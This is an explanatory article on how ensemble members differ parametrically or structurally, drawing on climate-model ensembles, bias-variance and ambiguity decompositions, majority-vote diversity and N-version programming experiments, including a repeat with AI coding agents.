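# Parametric and Structural Diversity in Machine Learning Ensembles

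## Ensembles and the two ways their members can differ

A machine learning ensemble combines the outputs of several models, called its members, into one answer using a fixed rule. People build ensembles in the hope that when one member is wrong, enough of the others will be right, or wrong in another direction, to improve the combined answer. How well the errors cancel depends on how the members differ. Members can come from the same recipe and differ only through chance variation in training, or they can come from recipes that rest on different assumptions.

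### Models, training runs and seeds

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the probability that the photograph shows a car. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the function, which range from a handful in the simplest models to billions in a large neural network. Its architecture is the form of the function, meaning which operations it applies, in what order, and where the parameters enter. A training run finds values for the parameters. It starts from some initial values, compares the model's outputs on a small batch of examples with their labels (the answers that people or some other process attached to the examples), and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers a measure of error, called the training objective. It repeats this on one batch after another, many thousands of times.

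Chance enters at several points, and a single number usually controls it. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, describes the random seed as the number that initialises a pseudorandom number generator. The generator typically sets the initial parameters. It may also pick the examples for each batch, and the units that dropout, a common training technique, switches off at each step. With a new seed and everything else unchanged, the run ends at different parameter values. (The same seed ought to give the same model twice, though Bethard notes that one widely used software library has a history of breaking this rule, especially on graphics processors.)

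Changing the random seed is an easy way to produce ensemble members. Bethard describes training one architecture with several seeds and letting the resulting models vote as a common approach, and he cites a system of eight models that differed only in their seeds. Of 85 language-processing articles that he classified by their use of seeds, 13 used them mainly to build ensembles.

The three usual ways to combine the members of an ensemble are voting, averaging and selection. In voting, each member gives one answer and the most common answer wins. Averaging returns the mean of the outputs, which is (f₁(x) + … + f_M(x)) / M for M members with outputs f₁(x), …, f_M(x) on an input x. Voting and averaging can give different results. If three members give probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 that a photograph shows a car, the mean is about 0.57, so averaging gives "car", while voting gives "not car"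 by two to one. Selection uses the output of a single member for each input and needs a rule for choosing that member.

When every member of an ensemble is wrong, no vote or selection rule can give the right answer. The share of inputs on which this happens is the co-failure rate, β. The oracle accuracy, 1 − β, is the score of a hypothetical selector that always picks a correct member when there is one. Averaging can occasionally do better, since two members that miss a temperature by two degrees in opposite directions have a mean that is exactly right. But averaging cannot cancel errors that all members make in the same direction.

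### Where the distinction comes from

Climate scientists have separated the two kinds of difference for more than twenty years. A climate model solves equations for the atmosphere, ocean and land on a grid of large cells. *Detection of potential structural deficiencies in a global aerosol model* (Prévost, Regayre and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of the UK Earth System Model in which a cell measures roughly 208 by 139 kilometres at the Equator. Clouds form at much smaller scales, so modellers represent them with approximate formulas, called parameterisations, which contain constants that nobody knows exactly.

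Modellers can therefore be wrong about the constants or about the formulas. *The importance and future development of perturbed parameter ensembles* (Carslaw, Regayre and colleagues, 2026) defines parametric uncertainty as the uncertainty in a model's outputs that comes from its parameter values while its equations and processes stay fixed. Structural uncertainty comes from the model's equations, resolution, assumptions and simplifications. To study parametric uncertainty, researchers use a perturbed-parameter ensemble, running one model many times with different combinations of constants. For structural uncertainty, they use a multi-model ensemble, which compares models from different research groups, whose equations differ. The best-known multi-model ensembles come from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), whose simulations inform the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel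 on Climate Change. In a third kind, the initial-condition ensemble, researchers run one model with one set of constants from slightly different starting states to show how much of the outcome is due to chaos.

Lucarini (2002), in *Towards a definition of climate science*, wrote that nobody can study structural uncertainty with only one model. Rerunning a model with new constants does not change the form of its equations, so studying that uncertainty requires comparing whole models.

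For example, Prévost and colleagues used 221 simulations in which 37 parameters varied together to train fast statistical approximations, which estimated the output for a million further combinations. They then compared the results with measurements across Europe for January 2017. No combination reproduced the observed sulfate concentrations in different regions at the same time, and forcing a compromise between regions made the model worse on most variables. The error therefore probably lies in the model's formulas, although a parameter outside the 37, or a value outside the ranges that experts had set, could still be at fault.

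Fixed equations can also produce patterns that look like discoveries, because links that the equations hard-code between variables become easy to find when only a few constants vary. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues, 2020) describes an ensemble of variants of HadCM3, a British climate model, in which one cloud feedback correlated strongly with climate sensitivity, the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. The correlation was absent in multi-model ensembles, although these were smaller. For this reason, Williamson and colleagues consider relationships that hold across different models more believable.

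Different equations often produce no more disagreement than different constants do. Carslaw and colleagues cite work in which the parametric spread of a single model was similar to the spread of a multi-model ensemble, and Prévost and colleagues cite cases where the parametric spread was as large or larger. The width of the spread therefore does not indicate which kind of difference produced it.

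Multi-model ensembles are also less varied than their lists of names suggest. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) report in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* that research groups share literature, ideas, parameterisations, evaluation data and sections of code. *ClimateSet* (2023), a collection of climate simulations for machine learning, gives the example of ACCESS-CM2, which uses the same atmospheric model as the HadGEM3 models. The UK Earth System Model has HadGEM3 as its physical core, so an ensemble that lists all three counts closely related physics three times.

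Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, found such kinship from model outputs alone. They grouped models by the patterns of temperature or rainfall in their control simulations, and found strong similarities between models from the same institution, models using versions of the same atmospheric component, and successive versions of the same model. A 2013 follow-up with the same main title concluded that most models in the next generation had strong ties to their predecessors, and that this interdependence "largely goes unnoticed". Kuma (2023), in *Climate Model Code Genealogy and Its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity*, used the literature on model code to trace the descent of 167 models and sort them into 12 main families, whose members often had similar climate properties.

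Similarity among an ensemble's members can give false confidence. Jewson and Hawkins (2009), in *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty*, judged that the spread of the third CMIP ensemble most likely understated the real uncertainty, because the models were similar and shared defects. Good performance of the ensemble mean does little to show whether the spread is too small. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, points out that under squared error or any other convex loss, algebra guarantees that the mean prediction is at least as accurate as the individual models are on average, whatever the models are like.

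### The distinction in machine learning

In a trained network, the architecture, objective and data correspond to the equations, and the parameter values after training correspond to the constants. A shared assumption is anything kept fixed across all members of an ensemble, including their training data and labels. Parametric diversity means differences between members that arise under a fixed set of assumptions. Structural diversity means differences in the assumptions themselves, and must be specified with respect to a particular assumption, such as architecture or training data.

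Let the recipe r be a list of such assumptions, and let s be a seed. Training T maps them to parameters θ = T(r, s). Two members with the same r and different s have only parametric diversity. If their recipes differ in only one entry, they are structurally diverse with respect to that entry alone.

The terms "parametric" and "structural" diversity come from simulation modelling and are not standard in machine learning, where "parametric" more often describes a model with a fixed number of parameters. The analogy is also imperfect, because climate modellers deliberately vary the constants of a perturbed-parameter ensemble over set ranges, whereas the final parameter values of a model trained from a given seed are determined by the training run. Since a seed usually sets the starting point of training, ensembles of models trained from different seeds resemble initial-condition ensembles about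 as much as perturbed-parameter ones.

Climate science offers a precedent for naming the assumption. Abramowitz and colleagues call a categorical statement about the overall independence of two models "far too simplistic", since a model is a large collection of process representations and two models may differ in only some of them. Two of their cautions apply directly to machine learning. Sharing a well-tested part, such as the standard equations of fluid motion, is no cause for concern. And two radically different treatments of a process may leave the output unchanged if the rest of the model is insensitive to it. Structural diversity is thus a difference between recipes, and measurement is needed to tell whether it changes the errors.

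It is fair to say that a seed carries no assumption about the problem, since, as Bethard observes, there is no intuitive explanation of why one seed should beat another. He still classifies the seed as a hyperparameter, a setting that people choose before training, alongside the learning rate (the size of each parameter adjustment). The learning rate is harder to classify. Changing it counts as structural diversity with respect to the learning rate, but the resulting diversity may be very small.

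Four pairs of models show how the definition works.

| Pair of members | What differs | What both hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Two seeds of one network | Parameter values only | Architecture, objective, data, labels |
| Two architectures trained on the same data | Architecture | Data, labels, usually the objective |
| One architecture trained on two unrelated datasets | Data, and perhaps the source of the labels | Architecture, usually the objective |
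| Two fine-tuned copies of one checkpoint | Fine-tuning data, or only the seed | Architecture, starting parameters, all earlier training data |

Training the same network twice with different random seeds produces only parametric diversity. If annotators labelled every van in the training photographs as a car, both runs learn that error.

Two different architectures trained on the same data are structurally diverse with respect to architecture, but the data can still mislead both. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) describe one way this can happen in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*. If cars in the training photographs mostly stand on highways, the highway predicts the label almost as well as the body of the car, and nothing in ordinary training prevents a model from relying on it. Such a model scores well on cars on highways but not on cars in fields. Two architectures may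 have different inductive biases, meaning preferences among solutions that fit the training data equally well. One might therefore rely on the highway and the other on the car body, but the shared data allow both to rely on the highway.

The pair with one architecture and two unrelated datasets reverses the situation. Suppose the second dataset shows cars in showrooms. Its misleading background is a polished floor, so the backgrounds no longer give the two members a reason to fail on the same photographs. The members still share whatever limits the architecture imposes. If it first shrinks every image to the same coarse grid, a distant car disappears for both. The datasets may also be less unrelated than they seem, because two teams that collect photographs separately can still draw on the same websites or follow the same labelling guidelines.

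The models in the last pair start from the same checkpoint, which is a saved set of parameters, and are fine-tuned, or trained further, from there. If two teams fine-tune the checkpoint on different data, the resulting models are structurally diverse only with respect to the fine-tuning data, because they share everything that came before it. If only the seed differs, the diversity is parametric. The seed has less to vary than in the first pair, since most of the starting parameters are already in place, but its effect need not be small. Bethard notes that pretrained language networks of the BERT type are quite sensitive to their seeds. The nearest climate analogue is a pair of models descended from one code base, which have different names but share much of their history.

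### Blind spots and hard inputs

Two models can fail on the same input because they share an assumption, or because the input itself is hard. If a photograph is so blurred that no person or machine could tell a car from a van, models of any design will fail on it, and their joint failure is no evidence that their designs have anything in common.

A blind spot, by contrast, is a set of inputs on which a model fails systematically but another competent solver succeeds. Cars in fields are a blind spot of the classifier that relies on highways, because people recognise them easily. A stray error that would disappear if the model were retrained with a new seed is not systematic, so it does not count as a blind spot.

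Climate scientists face the same problem and can quantify it. Part of any mismatch between a model and the observed weather comes from chaos, which even a perfect model could not reproduce. Abramowitz and colleagues report two proposals that independent simulations should therefore have an error correlation of 0.5, not zero, because the same observations enter both errors. Suppose two flawless models and the real climate each produce an independent random fluctuation with variance σ². Each model's error is its own fluctuation minus the real one, so it has variance 2σ². Both errors include the real fluctuation, so their covariance is σ² and their correlation is σ²/(2σ²) = 1/2.

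Similarly, a wrong label in a machine learning test set causes two correct models to be marked wrong on the same input. To attribute a joint failure to a shared assumption, an evaluator therefore needs a correct label and at least one solver, human or machine, that gets the input right. The judgment can change as solvers improve, because an input that no solver gets right today becomes part of a blind spot once one does.

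## What averaging removes and what it leaves

Averaging reduces the part of the members' errors that varies by chance between training runs, but leaves the part common to every run of the same recipe. For squared error, where the penalty is the squared distance between prediction and label, a short calculation separates the two parts.

### The squared error of an average

Suppose the label of an input x is y = t(x) + ε, where t(x) is the true value and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². An ensemble of M members predicts the mean f̄ of their outputs f₁, …, f_M. Because training involves chance, each output is a random quantity. Let E[·] stand for the mean over many repetitions of the training and many draws of the noise. The ensemble's error on x then splits into three pieces:

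f̄ − y = (E[f̄] − t) + (f̄ − E[f̄]) − ε

The difference E[f̄] − t is a fixed number. The other two pieces vary around zero, and they vary independently, because the noise in a new label has no effect on models that have already finished training. Squaring the sum and taking the mean therefore makes all the cross products vanish:

E[(f̄ − y)²] = σ² + (E[f̄] − t)² + Var(f̄)

An ensemble's expected squared error is the sum of noise, squared bias and variance. No model can reduce the noise. The bias is the gap between the truth and the ensemble's average prediction over repeated training. Members that differ only in their seeds have the same expected prediction, and so does their average, so increasing the number of members, M, changes the variance but not the squared bias.

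How far the variance falls depends on how closely the members' predictions move together. Suppose every member has variance s² and every pair has correlation ρ, and hence covariance ρs². The variance of the sum of the outputs contains M variances and M(M − 1) covariances, since each pair counts twice. Dividing the sum by M divides its variance by M²:

Var(f̄) = [Ms² + M(M − 1)ρs²] / M² = ρs² + (1 − ρ)s²/M

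Adding members shrinks (1 − ρ)s²/M towards zero and does nothing to ρs². One can express the same fact as an effective number of members, meaning the number of uncorrelated members whose average would have the same variance. Setting s²/M_eff equal to the expression above gives

M_eff = M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.6, three members are worth 3/2.2 = 1.36 uncorrelated ones and ten are worth 1.56. No number of them is worth more than 1/0.6 = 1.67. (The participation ratio, another count of effective members, uses a different formula and generally gives a different answer.)

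Negative correlation would be better than independence, but a large ensemble cannot have much of it. Li, Paffenroth and Berthiaume (2021), in *Neural Network Ensembles*, prove that the average correlation between pairs of members cannot fall below −1/(M − 1). With equal variances this follows from the formula above, because a lower ρ would make the variance of the average negative. Three members can in principle reach −0.5, where their fluctuations cancel completely, but 101 members cannot go below −0.01.

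The ρ in these formulas describes how predictions for one input vary together around their own means. It differs from error correlation, which compares failures across many inputs and also reflects shared bias.

Shared training data is one source of a positive ρ. Suppose all members train on the same dataset with independent seeds. Each member's variance s² is then the sum of V_data, which comes from the random draw of the dataset, and V_seed, which comes from the seed. Two members share only the data part, so ρ = V_data/(V_data + V_seed). A correlation of 0.6 would mean that the dataset accounts for 60 per cent of each member's variance, and averaging over more seeds would not remove that share.

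*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood et al., 2023) notes that the randomness in such calculations can come from any chance element of training, including a network's initial weights. If the imagined repetitions vary only the seed and keep the dataset fixed, ρ becomes zero and the peculiarities of the dataset count as bias instead of variance, but the total error does not change. "Bias" here covers everything the repetitions hold fixed, so it does not depend on the architecture alone.

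### A floor that more members cannot lower

Statisticians call a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the true relationship. For example, no straight line a + bx reproduces the target y = x², with x spread evenly over [−1, 1] and no noise. The line with the lowest mean squared error is flat, at the curve's mean height of 1/3. Its error is the mean of x⁴ minus the square of 1/3, or 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45, about 0.089.

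Different training samples give different lines. When the samples are large, the lines scatter around the flat one, some tilting up and some down, and their average approaches the constant 1/3. Two such lines are 1/3 + x/4 and 1/3 − x/4. Each has an error of 79/720 (0.110). Their average is exactly 1/3, with an error of 64/720, which is 4/45 again. A thousand more lines would not help, because the average of any set of straight lines is a straight line, and no straight line has an error below 4/45. At both ends of the interval the ensemble predicts 1/3 where the truth is 1, a simple case of models built the same way failing on the same inputs. (Very small samples make matters worse. Lines drawn through two random points of the curve average to the constant 0, whose error is 1/5.)

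The averaged predictions of two neural networks, unlike those of two lines, usually can't be reproduced by a single model of the same size, so an ensemble can do better than the best single network of its kind. Its error still can't go below the error of the training recipe's expected prediction.

A second family, a + b|x|, has V-shaped graphs. Its best member is |x| − 1/6, with an error of 1/180 (0.0056), a sixteenth of the lines' floor. An ensemble of many lines and many V-shapes, with equal total weight on each family, approaches |x|/2 + 1/12. That curve's error is 19/720 (0.026), which is far below the lines' floor but nearly five times the error of the V-shapes alone.

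The errors at individual points show why. At x = 0, the lines predict 1/3 too high and the V-shapes 1/6 too low, so the average is only 1/12 too high, closer than either. At x = 1, both predict too low, the lines by 2/3 and the V-shapes by 1/6, so the average is 5/12 too low.

Adding a different family can therefore bring an ensemble's error below the first family's floor, which adding more members of the same family cannot do. But the new floor may still be higher than that of the better family alone, in which case it is better to use that family by itself.

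Unequal weights do not rescue this particular mixture. With weight w on the lines and 1 − w on the V-shapes, the error is 1/180 + w²/12, which is smallest at w = 0. More generally, let A be the mean squared error of the worse predictor, B that of the better one, and C the mean product of their errors. The mixture's error is

w²A + (1 − w)²B + 2w(1 − w)C.

At w = 0 this changes at the rate 2(C − B), so a little weight on the worse predictor helps exactly when C is smaller than B. For lines and V-shapes, C is 1/180, the same as B. The V-shaped family includes the flat lines (b = 0), so fitting it already captures everything a flat line could contribute.

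Pairing the lines with a different model changes the result. The best curve of the form cx⁴ is (9/7)x⁴, with an error of 4/245 (0.016). Its errors tend to have the opposite sign to those of the flat line, and C is −4/441. Giving the lines a weight of 7/34, about a fifth, lowers the error to 0.011, even though their own error is more than five times the curve's. Equal weights would have raised it to 0.022. A weak member with a different design can therefore be worth including, but only if its errors fall in the right places and there is a way to estimate how much weight to give it.

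### Disagreement and what it is worth

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, give the exact size of the gain over the average member that Manski's convexity argument guarantees under squared error. Let the weights wᵢ be positive and sum to one, and let f̄ be the weighted mean of the outputs. Writing fᵢ − y as (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y), squaring and summing removes the cross term, because the weighted deviations from a weighted mean sum to zero. Rearranging gives the ambiguity decomposition:

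(f̄ − y)² = Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − y)² − Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)²

The ensemble's error is the members' average error minus their ambiguity, which is the spread of their outputs around the ensemble's output. Ambiguity does not depend on the label y, so one can measure it on unlabelled inputs. Krogh and Vedelsby used this to decide which examples to label next. They trained five networks on a square wave and, at each step, labelled whichever of 800 random inputs produced the most ambiguity. The ensemble generalised significantly better than one trained on random examples.

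Since the ensemble's error cannot be negative, high ambiguity on an input guarantees that the networks' average error there is also high. The average error can still be high when ambiguity is low. For example, strongly biased networks compute similar functions and agree with one another even outside the training data, so averaging them removes almost none of their error.

The amount of ambiguity, like the spread of a climate ensemble, does not show whether the disagreement is parametric or structural. The two tilted lines differ parametrically and the flat line and V-shape differ structurally, but both pairs have an ambiguity of 15/720. Averaging leaves an error of 79/720 − 15/720 = 64/720 (0.089) for the tilted lines and 34/720 − 15/720 = 19/720 (0.026) for the flat line and V-shape.

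Raising ambiguity also tends to make the individual networks less accurate. Krogh and Vedelsby tried training each of the five networks with a different 40 of the 200 examples held out, hoping that the extra disagreement would outweigh the loss of data. The ensemble's error was the same as with no examples held out. In other set-ups, holding out examples sometimes lowered the error and sometimes raised it.

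Ueda and Nakano (1996), in *Generalization error of ensemble estimators*, took the mean over repeated training and expressed the ensemble's error through bias, variance, covariance and noise. *Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the result without the noise term:

expected squared error = (average bias)² + (1/M)(average variance) + (1 − 1/M)(average covariance)

If every variance is s² and every covariance is ρs², the last two terms reduce to the equal-correlation formula above. Biases keep their signs when averaged, so biases in opposite directions cancel before the squaring, as they did at x = 0, where 1/3 and −1/6 averaged to 1/12.

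Both decompositions hold only for squared error and the arithmetic mean. Wood and colleagues extend the idea to every loss that splits additively into noise, bias and variance. One such loss is cross-entropy, the usual training objective for classifiers that output probabilities. Their general form is

expected loss = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity,

where "bias" means the loss itself (the squared quantity in the case of squared error), and diversity is the expected ambiguity. The combination rule has to suit the loss: it must return the prediction with the smallest average loss measured against the members' predictions. For squared error this is the ordinary mean. For cross-entropy with two classes it means averaging the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). In their example, members that give probabilities of 0.7 and 0.97 combine to 0.896, whereas the ordinary mean would be 0.835.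 People who average the probabilities directly, as many do, still get a cross-entropy no higher than the members' average, but the size of the gain then depends on the label.

Structural diversity can reduce an ensemble's bias. The ensemble's bias equals the average bias of its members minus what Wood and colleagues call disparity, a measure of how far apart the members' expected predictions are. Members from one family have the same expected prediction, so their disparity is zero and combining them does not reduce bias. In the mixture of lines and V-shapes, the average bias is 34/720 and the disparity is 15/720. Wood and colleagues discuss different model families, but any difference in recipe that shifts the expected prediction, such as a new source of training data, also creates disparity.

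In experiments on California house prices, they built ensembles of regression trees by bagging, training each tree on a random resample of the data. As an ensemble grew, the average bias and average variance of its trees stayed constant, and the whole improvement came from diversity, which in a single-family ensemble cannot exceed the average variance. With trees of unlimited depth, an ensemble of 30 had an error of 0.30, and the error of larger ensembles approached the average bias of about 0.28. Besides the limitations of trees, that bias includes label noise, because the researchers measured it against the recorded labels, and most of the error due to the particular training set, because each repetition reused 90 per cent of that set.

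A more diverse ensemble can perform worse. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, networks with 20 hidden units were more diverse than networks with 100, but the larger networks made the better ensemble because their average bias and variance were much lower. When Wood and colleagues changed only the number of trees or networks, diversity correlated almost perfectly with the gain in classification accuracy (r² above 0.99). When they fixed the number of trees at ten and varied their depth, r² fell to about 0.59. They conclude that maximising diversity is the wrong aim.

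### Why disagreement can hurt a vote

Majority voting offers no guarantee like the one for averaging. Brown and Kuncheva (2010), in *“Good” and “Bad” Diversity in Majority Vote Ensembles*, derive the reason for two classes and an odd number of members. Let d be the fraction of members that disagree with the majority on some input. If the majority is right, the vote's error is 0 and the members' average error is d, so voting gains d. If the majority is wrong, the vote's error is 1 and the average error is 1 − d, so voting loses d. Over all inputs,

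vote error = average member error − good diversity + bad diversity,

where good diversity is the mean disagreement on inputs that the majority gets right, and bad diversity the mean disagreement on those that it gets wrong. A correct vote in a losing minority is wasted, and so is any correct vote beyond the number that a majority needs.

Three ensemble members that are each right 60 per cent of the time can produce very different combined results depending on how their correct answers overlap. In the "pattern of success", exactly two members are right on 90 per cent of inputs and none on the rest. In the "pattern of failure", all three are right on 40 per cent of inputs and exactly one is right on the other 60 per cent.

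| Arrangement of correct answers | Good diversity | Bad diversity | Vote error | Co-failure rate β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern of success | 0.300 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Independent members | 0.144 | 0.096 | 0.352 | 0.064 |
| Pattern of failure | 0 | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0 |

The co-failure rate can be low even when the vote error is high. In the pattern of failure, at least one member is right on every input, so a selector that always chose a correct member would make no mistakes, yet the vote is wrong more often than any single member. As such ensembles grow, the worst possible vote error approaches twice the error rate of the individual members.

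Pairwise comparisons between members are not enough to predict the outcome either. In *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues listed all 28 ways three classifiers can each be right on six of ten items. Majority-vote accuracy ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. It beat the 0.648 expected from independent classifiers in 12 cases, equalled the individual accuracy of 0.6 in 11, and fell below 0.6 in 5.

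Comparing the classifiers in pairs cannot distinguish two of the 28 cases. In both, every pair is right together on four items and wrong together on two, but the vote has an accuracy of 0.8 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. For three equally correlated voters, the vote's accuracy is 3a − 2u, where a is the share of items on which a given pair is right and u is the share on which all three are right. In both cases a is 0.4, but u is 0.2 in the first and 0.4 in the second. The variance of an average depends only on pairs of members, while the accuracy of a vote also depends on how often larger groups are right or wrong together. Li and colleagues use a formula for the vote of equally accurate, equally correlated members that leaves out this higher-order dependence. For these figures it gives 0.624, which is far from either true value.

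Negative dependence between pairs of members still usually helps. Kuncheva, Whitaker and Shipp (2003), in *Limits on the majority vote accuracy in classifier fusion*, found that the largest possible improvement requires all pairs to have the same negative dependence, though they say the link between dependence and accuracy is not straightforward. Wood and colleagues prove that a better measure of disagreement cannot remove this difficulty, because when the score is the share of wrong answers, the gain from combining always depends on the correct labels, whatever the combination rule. If two members label a photograph "car" and one labels it "van", whether the disagreement helps or harms depends on what the photograph shows.

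These extremes may be rare in practice, and Kuncheva and colleagues did not know which of their 28 arrangements real classifiers would tend to produce. *A Diversity-Aware Model for Majority Vote Ensemble Accuracy* reports extensive experiments that contradict earlier findings of no clear link between common diversity measures and voting accuracy. Such a link can hold across typical ensembles even though exceptions are mathematically possible, but anyone relying on it for a new ensemble would need labelled examples to check that the ensemble is typical.

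## Why models built the same way fail on the same inputs

In the 1980s, software engineers worked out why programs in an ensemble tend to fail on the same inputs even when they are written separately. Their theory applies almost unchanged to models trained with the same recipe.

### The independence conjecture and its test

In N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis introduced in 1977, several teams write a program from the same specification without consulting each other. All the versions run on every input, and the system adopts the majority answer. Chen and Avizienis conjectured that this independence would greatly reduce the probability of identical faults in two or more versions.

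Engineers often made the stronger assumption that the failures of separately written versions are statistically independent. Two versions that each fail on one input in a thousand would then both fail on only one in a million. By the mid-1980s, pairs of separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They used 27 programs, nine by students at the University of Virginia and 18 by students at the University of California, Irvine. All the students worked from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program reads simulated radar echoes, checks fifteen conditions (for example, whether a set of echoes fits inside a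 circle of a given radius) and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, though they could consult any reference book. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set of tests, because a common set might have filtered out common faults.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs. Each program produced 241 results per input, and any difference from the results of a "gold" program, which had already gone through several million tests, counted as a failure. Individually the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 127 such inputs. The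 test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence with 99 per cent confidence.

Writing the programs at different universities did little to prevent them from failing on the same inputs. Program 7, from Virginia, failed on 71 inputs, and programs 12 and 14, both from Irvine, also failed on all 71.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. The omission made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Yet that shared fault made programs fail together on only eight inputs. Seemingly unrelated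 faults in different parts of two programs also caused failures on the same inputs.

Voting still greatly reduced failures. According to the published counts, the average program failed on 702 of the million inputs, while the average majority vote of three programs failed on 37. If the programs had failed independently, that number would have been about one.

### The dispute

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, argued that the experiment had examined a casual classroom process with too little testing and no proper development rules. They said a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They pointed to their own study of six programs, where 82 faults were removed before acceptance and only one pair of those was identical.

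Knight and Leveson (1990) responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had followed the method of Chen's and Kelly's earlier experiments and had obtained better programs. Their average failure rate was 0.0007, compared with 0.27 in Kelly's experiment, although Kelly may have chosen difficult test inputs. They found no evidence that the six-program study had tested independence. Counting identical faults could not show whether the programs failed independently, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. A NASA-led group that included Kelly later tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence.

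The evidence on this point favours Knight and Leveson, who concluded only that independence did not hold for their particular problem. It was reasonable to ask whether a stricter process would weaken the dependence, but by 1990 nobody had run the controlled comparison needed to find out.

Joseph also objected to the definition of failure, arguing that a majority of wrong versions produces a wrong output only if their errors are similar. Otherwise, the voter can at least detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system also fails if it gives no answer when one is needed. The same question arises for classifiers with more than two classes. If two of three members choose different wrong classes and the third is correct, the vote is a three-way tie.

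*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which are language models equipped with tools for writing programs. It kept the original specification, the 200-test screen and the million random inputs, and 48 programs from 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language passed the screen. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. This excess was smaller than the students', but voting helped less. It cut average failures by a factor of three, from 387 to 131, compared with a factor of 19 for the students' programs. The averages imply that when programs failed together on an input, about 30 per cent of all possible trios gave a wrong majority, compared with 3 per cent for the students. The agents' programs therefore failed in larger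 groups, which the count of coincident failures does not measure. Even so, about two thirds of the trios never failed.

Ron and colleagues traced many joint failures to hard or ambiguous passages in the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson judged that none of the common faults in their earlier study came from ambiguity.

### The difficulty function

The students' programs did not fail independently, even though the students had worked independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already explained how this can happen in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. In their model, a development process could produce many different programs, each with some probability, and θ(x) is the probability that a program drawn from this distribution fails on input x. They call θ the intensity of coincident errors, while Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software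 design diversity*, call it the difficulty function.

Now draw two versions independently. On one particular input x, the failure of the first has no bearing on the failure of the second, so both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)². If the input is random as well, a single version fails with probability E[θ] and both fail with probability E[θ²], where the means run over the inputs that the system will meet. The variance of θ is its mean square minus the square of its mean, so

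P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term, (E[θ])², is the rate at which two versions would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is never negative, so two versions from one process fail together at least this often on average. The two rates are equal only if all inputs are equally difficult, except for a set of inputs with probability zero. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications.

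Suppose the probability θ that a version fails on a given input is 0.5 for a hard 10 per cent of inputs and 0.01 for the rest. A single version then fails with probability 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.059. If two versions failed independently, both would fail with probability 0.059² ≈ 0.0035. The true probability is 0.1 × 0.5² + 0.9 × 0.01² ≈ 0.0251, about seven times as high.

When the first version fails, the input is probably hard, because 85 per cent of that version's failures fall on hard inputs. The second version has an even chance of failing on a hard input. Given that the first version has failed, the probability that the second also fails therefore rises from 0.059 to 0.0251/0.059, or about 0.43, even though neither version influences the other.

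Versions that rarely fail can still tend to fail on the same inputs. In an example from Littlewood and colleagues, 99 per cent of inputs cause no version to fail, and a single version fails with probability 0.0058. Two versions fail together with probability 0.0037, about 110 times the rate expected if their failures were independent. A second version would therefore be correct on only about a third of the inputs where the first fails.

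Knight and Leveson's counts allow a rough estimate of the same quantities for real programs. If k programs fail on an input, k(k − 1)/2 pairs fail together. Over all inputs, this gives 4,550 joint failures for 351 pairs of programs, or 13 per pair. If the programs had failed independently at the average rate, there would have been 0.5 per pair. When one randomly chosen program failed on an input, a second had about a 1.8 per cent chance of failing on it too, compared with 0.07 per cent on a random input.

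Adding versions to a vote can reduce its error only so far. On an input of difficulty θ, three versions produce a wrong majority with probability 3θ² − 2θ³. With the difficulties of 0.5 and 0.01, the vote's error is 0.0503, barely below the 0.059 of a single version. If the versions failed independently, it would be 0.0100. More versions bring the error on the easy inputs close to zero, but on an input with θ = 0.5 the majority is wrong half the time for any odd number of voters. The overall error therefore never falls below 0.05, much as bias sets a floor on the error of averaging.

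If θ on the hard inputs is 0.6 instead, adding versions eventually increases the error. The error is 0.069 with one version, 0.065 with three and 0.071 with seven. It approaches 0.1 as the ensemble grows, because the majority vote of a large ensemble is almost always wrong on inputs that most versions get wrong.

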